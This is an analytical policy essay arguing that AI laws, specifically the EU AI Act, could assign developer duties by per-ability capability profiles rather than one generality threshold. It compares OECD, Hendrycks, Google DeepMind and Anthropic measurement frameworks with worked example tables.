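Legislators could attach each duty to the abilities that make it necessary, instead of asking whether a model is general. An evaluator would measure each ability and publish the scores as a capability profile, with no overall number. A developer whose model scored high enough in biology would then have to test it for biological misuse, regardless of its other scores.

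### Two models with the same average

Suppose a regulator measures five abilities on a scale from 0 to 5, and two invented models get these scores.

| Ability | Office model | Laboratory model |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding and writing text | 4 | 3 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 3 | 4 |
| Planning and operating software | 4 | 2 |
| Biology relevant to weapons | 1 | 5 |
| Exploiting security flaws | 3 | 1 |
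| Average | 3 | 3 |

Any cut-off on the average treats the two models alike. A cut-off of 3.0 gives both developers every duty, while 3.1 gives them none, even though the laboratory model could give expert help with a biological weapon. A profile rule sets a separate condition for each duty.

| Duty | Condition | Office model | Laboratory model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | At least 3 on four abilities | Yes | No |
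| Records of what the model does unsupervised | At least 4 for planning and operating software | Yes | No |
| Biological safety tests and filters | At least 4 for biology | No | Yes |
| Tests for help with cyberattacks | At least 4 for security flaws | No | No |
| Protection against theft | At least 4 for biology or security flaws | No | Yes |

Each developer has two duties, and the two developers share none. Suppose the next version of the office model scores 4 for exploiting security flaws. Its developer would gain two more duties, the cyberattack tests and protection against theft. The model's average would rise to 3.2, so under a single line at 3.1 the same improvement would trigger all five duties at once, including biological tests, even though the model has almost no knowledge of biology.

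A profile rule doesn't remove the question of generality, because the documentation duty still depends on breadth. But a wrong answer would affect one duty instead of five. The table leaves out copyright duties because they don't depend on any ability.

### Profiles based on human abilities

Several groups have built scales that such a rule might use, though they didn't build them to decide who has legal duties. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, released a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators in 2025. *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates AI from 1 to 5 on nine human abilities. Level 1 covers problems that researchers solved long ago, and level 5 means that AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. Language, creativity, vision, and the combined category of knowledge, learning and memory are at level 3. Social interaction, problem solving, metacognition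 (monitoring one's own thinking), handling objects and robotic intelligence are at level 2.

No single system has this profile. The ratings describe the best AI of any kind in November 2024, so the language rating is based on language models and the rating for handling objects is based on factory robot arms. For creativity, the example at level 3 is the game-playing program AlphaZero, while language models are typically at level 2. A regulator would have to rate each model from scratch.

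The nine scales are also hard to compare. On the knowledge scale, AI stops inventing facts only at level 5, yet on the metacognition scale it can critically evaluate what it knows at level 3. The OECD acknowledges that it may need to harmonise the scales. The OECD also explains that every rating is a 2 or a 3 because the experts put what AI could already do at the lower levels and what it couldn't yet do reliably at the upper ones. A legal cut-off of 3 on all nine scales would therefore mean something different on each.

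Even the rule for reaching a level is inconsistent. The overview requires a system to have "most aspects" of a level, while the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* refers to "all aspects". Language models received a 3 for language despite weak analytical reasoning, invented facts and an inability to keep learning, which fits only the "most aspects" rule. The difference hardly matters in a guide for the public, but a company whose duties depended on its rating would have good reason to argue over which rule applies.

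More than 50 experts helped develop the indicators, according to the OECD. They used formal tests where these existed and their own judgement elsewhere, for example on social interaction. *From PISA to AI*, a post on the OECD's AI website, promised new ratings for early 2026. However, the project's page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, lists publications up to May 2026 and no revised ratings.

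The most recent of those publications, *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026), compares AI's abilities with those that each occupation requires. A small gap means that AI is close to being able to do the work. Regulators could list the abilities that a harmful activity requires and calculate the gap in the same way. This would suit harms that depend on several abilities at once, which a separate cut-off for each ability handles badly.

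*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores individual models on ten abilities, each worth 10 percentage points. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists derived from more than a century of factor analyses of human test scores.

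| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got 36 of the 40 points for the first four abilities and 21 of the 60 for the rest, so its total depends heavily on which abilities are on the list. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system with 90% for speed and nothing for storing memories would get 9 points from those two abilities, and Reynolds doubts that anyone should call a system generally intelligent if it can't retain new information. Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept the point, warning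 that even a system with a total of 90% could be badly impaired without long-term memory, and they recommend publishing the profile alongside the total. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that evaluators should disclose how they chose the weights and adapted the tests, because those choices, unlike the psychological theory, are not independent of AI.

A score of 100% would be the wrong cut-off for the EU's definition, since people already used GPT-4, which scored 27%, for a wide range of tasks. The scores are also old, as the official page for the AGI definition by Hendrycks and colleagues still shows only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anyone can grade a newer model by hand, but two graders may reach different totals.

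In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Gary Marcus, who had worked on the definition with Hendrycks, replied that Huang had given no evidence and no definition. The consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* supports Huang's claim, using its own criteria. It also finds that Astra can write new software tools for itself, but loses what it has learned when a session ends and collaborates unreliably. These specific findings would help a regulator more than the verdict on AGI, whichever side is right.

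Google DeepMind's framework has a scale with a plainer meaning, the percentage of adults that a system outperforms. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide cognition into eight basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. They add problem solving and social cognition, which combine the others. The procedure has three steps:

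1. Evaluators give the system private tasks for each faculty, and an independent party audits the tasks and the results.
2. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools.
3. Evaluators report where the system falls in the human distribution for each faculty, with a margin of error.

A model's percentile among adults would stay the same when a competitor released a better model, and a judge could understand a cut-off such as "better than half of adults". The scale is less useful for measuring dangerous expertise. A representative sample of adults contains very few virologists, so a model could outperform 99% of the sample in biology and still be far from able to help design a weapon.

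The framework isn't ready for use in law. Burnell and colleagues show profiles of only three hypothetical systems, and they find large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a competition on the data-science website Kaggle to create new evaluations.

The two AGI frameworks differ on whether workarounds should count. For example, a model with no long-term memory can reread a long record of its earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues think this hides a weakness, while Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. The second approach makes more sense for a regulator worried about harm, because a user can do the same damage whether the model has an ability itself or relies on a workaround. But the EU's duties fall on the model's maker, which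 may not control the tools that other companies add.

### Thresholds for particular dangers

Some developers already tie safeguards to specific abilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its framework for catastrophic risks, pairs capability thresholds with mitigations. Two of the thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can do the work of the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Both thresholds depend on what a person could do with the model's help, so nobody has to decide how intelligent or broad the model is.

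A developer can assess one model separately for each kind of risk. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 had CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, that it was below the threshold for automating AI research, and that the risk from its own aims and behaviour was very low. Restrictions can also apply to particular subjects. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked so that people could use it for other things. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the launch, lists biology, cyberattacks and the development of advanced AI as the three subjects on which a weaker model takes over. Under a single threshold for the whole model, Anthropic would have had to release all of Fable 5's abilities or none.

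These thresholds are still open to dispute. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reached the same conclusion "with some uncertainty" and kept the existing biological safeguards on Fable 5.1, the version for general use. Anthropic (2026) had also revised the threshold for new weapons on 26 May. The company therefore sets and revises the threshold and decides whether its own models have crossed it. A regulator that adopted such thresholds would have to take over at least the decision about whether a model has crossed them.

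The law would also have to specify whether evaluators test a model with its safeguards on or off. If they tested Fable 5 with its biology filter on, it would score very low on biology, and its developer would no longer have to keep the filter. Evaluators have to measure the ability with safeguards off to decide whether the safeguards are necessary, then test separately how well they work.

| Instrument | What it measures | Scale | Who scores | Published result |
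|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD indicators | Nine human abilities, including physical ones | Levels 1 to 5 | Panels of experts | All at 2 or 3 in November 2024 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten human abilities | 0 to 10 points each | Anyone, by hand | GPT-5: 57 in total |
| Google DeepMind | Ten faculties | Percentage of adults outperformed | Evaluators, with an independent audit | Hypothetical systems only |
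| Anthropic's biology thresholds | Help with making weapons | CB-1 and CB-2 | Anthropic | Mythos 5.1: CB-1 but not CB-2 |

The first three instruments would help with duties that depend on general competence, such as documentation. They contain no scale for weapons expertise, so a rule based on capability profiles would also need a separate measure of that expertise.

### When a changed model counts as new

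A profile becomes outdated when someone changes the model. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose measuring the four domains of the categorisation framework before and after the change, then adding up the differences:

distance = |change in domain 1| + |change in domain 2| + |change in domain 3| + |change in domain 4|

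The vertical bars mean that a fall in a score counts the same as an equal rise. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the regulator could treat the model as new. Three hypothetical changes to a model that scores 3 in every domain show how the measure works.

| Version | Search | Comprehension | Learning | Reasoning | Distance | Largest single change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better at everything | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
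| Much better at reasoning | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Much worse at reasoning | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Pacchiardi and colleagues considered using the largest change in any one capability but prefer the sum of the changes, because it keeps track of successive updates. If one update raises reasoning by a point and the next raises comprehension by a point, the sum is 2 and the largest change is only 1. The sum tracks successive updates only if the regulator compares each version with the original. If it compares each version with the one before, a company can transform a model through many small updates without crossing the threshold.

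Like an average, the sum gives three very different changes the same number. It also counts removing an ability the same as adding it. Under a profile rule, the regulator could check whether the model's updated scores meet the condition for any further duty, without deciding whether the model is new.

Four broad domains can easily miss a narrow change. A company might train a model on material about weapons and leave its scores for reasoning and comprehension almost unchanged. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe another method that could detect this, which compares two models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions and corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

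similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose the original and the changed model each answer 70% of a set of four-option questions correctly and choose the same option on 80% of them. By chance, both would be right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of questions and would choose the same wrong option on 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 3%, so the expected agreement is 52%. The similarity is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58, where 1 would mean identical answers. The two models have the same score but are clearly different. The result depends strongly on which questions are used, and a general test would still provide little information about weapons.

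Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles for this purpose because the EU's category is about breadth. That choice is reasonable for deciding whether a general-purpose model has changed overall, but not whether it has become more dangerous. They leave the threshold for either method to policymakers.

### Objections to a profile rule

The most obvious difficulty with capability profiles is that they replace one disputed line with several. If a model has a 5% chance of landing on the wrong side of each of five cut-offs, and the errors are unrelated, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, compared with 5% for a single cut-off with the same error rate. But a mistake at the single cut-off gets all five duties wrong, so the expected number of wrong duties is 0.25 in both cases. In practice, separate scores usually contain more error than their average, so a profile rule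 might get somewhat more duties wrong through measurement error. It would still avoid mistakes that a single line would cause even with perfect measurement, such as requiring biological tests for the office model.

More cut-offs also mean more work for lawyers, since a company could contest each one, but evidence can help to settle these disputes. It is hard to determine whether a model can replace a scarce weapons expert, but that question relates much more clearly to the duty than whether an average of 3.9 is close enough to 4.0.

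Small developers may be unable to afford the tests, because some require a lot of human work. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the verdict on Mythos 5.1, points out that the verdict depended heavily on such evaluations. A public body could bear some of the other costs once for everyone by writing private tests and collecting the human results that Google DeepMind's framework requires. Evaluators could then reserve the expensive studies for models that come close to a danger threshold on cheaper tests. A company that adapts someone else's model could start from the original model's profile, although Pacchiardi and colleagues expect even a before-and-after comparison to be "moderately burdensome".

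Another objection is that classifications of human abilities may not fit AI. Psychologists derived Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from differences among people, and few people resemble GPT-5, which scored full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Burnell and colleagues think that some parts of human cognition are probably irrelevant to AI and that AI probably has processes people lack. A model that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence is an extreme case, because no human faculty corresponds to that task.

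For legal purposes, however, the list of abilities has to predict what people can do with a model, which evaluators can check. It doesn't have to describe how the model works inside. The OECD also prefers human abilities over work tasks because there are far fewer abilities. If a human ability predicts nothing useful about AI, regulators can drop it. Where a single average predicts results as well as the full profile, as it nearly does for some broad models, they can drop most of the profile.

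Dangerous abilities that nobody has listed are harder to deal with. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills, for example, and Anthropic's thresholds cover only the dangers that Anthropic has anticipated. A single average has the same problem, since it can only combine the abilities that someone chose to measure. Regulators could require developers to report any serious hazard they discover, even if it is not on the list, and could add new abilities after incidents. This would reduce the problem, but regulators would still learn of some dangers too late.

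A profile of abilities also omits what a model tends to do. Burnell and colleagues give willingness to take risks as an example, and Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding such tendencies to the profile. Without them, a regulator could miss a change like the one that occurred when researchers made models friendlier and the models became less reliable.

### Testing many models, assigning duties to fewer

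A mixed design would keep simple measures for deciding which models to test and use capability profiles to set the duties. A developer would have to submit a model for a short set of tests if the model's training compute exceeded a threshold or it could take instructions for flexible tasks. The scores would then determine which duties applied and whether the model needed more thorough testing.

Compute is much better suited to deciding which models must be tested than to identifying general-purpose models. If a compute threshold included a large transcription model by mistake, for example, the developer would have to put it through one round of tests but would have no duties that depend on abilities the model lacks.

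The next table shows that the two conditions apply to different models. Its last column adds a condition for models trained mainly on biological data, similar to the condition in the 2023 US executive order.

| Model | Over 10²³ FLOP? | Takes flexible instructions? | Mainly biological data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad text model, 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | Yes | No |
| Speech transcription, 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | No | No |
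| Small distilled chatbot, 1.8 × 10²² FLOP | No | Yes | No |
| ESM3, largest version | Yes | No | Yes |
| ESM3, downloadable version | No | No | Yes |

The compute condition alone misses the distilled chatbot, and the instructability condition alone misses both versions of ESM3. Using both still misses the downloadable ESM3, which only the training data condition catches. If ESM3 were then tested on written questions, even about biology, it would score zero and its developer would have no duties, so the training data condition would have to lead to tests designed for protein models.

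A rule based on instructability would also cover a huge number of small chatbots, many of them near-duplicates like those Ilić and Gignac had to remove from their sample. Regulators would need a way to exempt copies that behave almost exactly like a model already tested.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe how researchers could find a measure of change to a model that predicts shifts in its capability profile. They would apply a common kind of change, such as storing a model's parameters with less numerical precision, to several models in varying amounts, and measure each model's profile before and after. If the amount of change reliably predicted the shift in the profile, regulators could set a limit on that amount and test only the models that exceeded it. Nobody has yet shown that the prediction is accurate enough, and it would probably differ from one method of adaptation to another.

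Regulators could check the compute threshold in a similar way, by testing a random sample of models below it. If 4 of 100 had scores that would trigger serious duties, the threshold would be missing roughly 4% of the models below it, and they could decide whether to lower it. The Commission can't check its present threshold this way without an agreed measure of generality.

A capability profile can't be used to assign duties that apply before a model is finished, because nobody can measure the finished model's abilities until it exists. A duty to protect a model against theft may need to apply during training, and a duty to record the sources of training data has to apply from the start. The law would still need to base these duties on compute or some other early sign, perhaps making them provisional so that the regulator could lift them after testing.

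The Commission could require more testing under its existing powers, but it couldn't adopt the whole design through new guidelines. The AI Act applies its documentation and copyright duties to general-purpose models as a category, so legislators would have to amend it before a model's capability profile could determine which of those duties its developer has.
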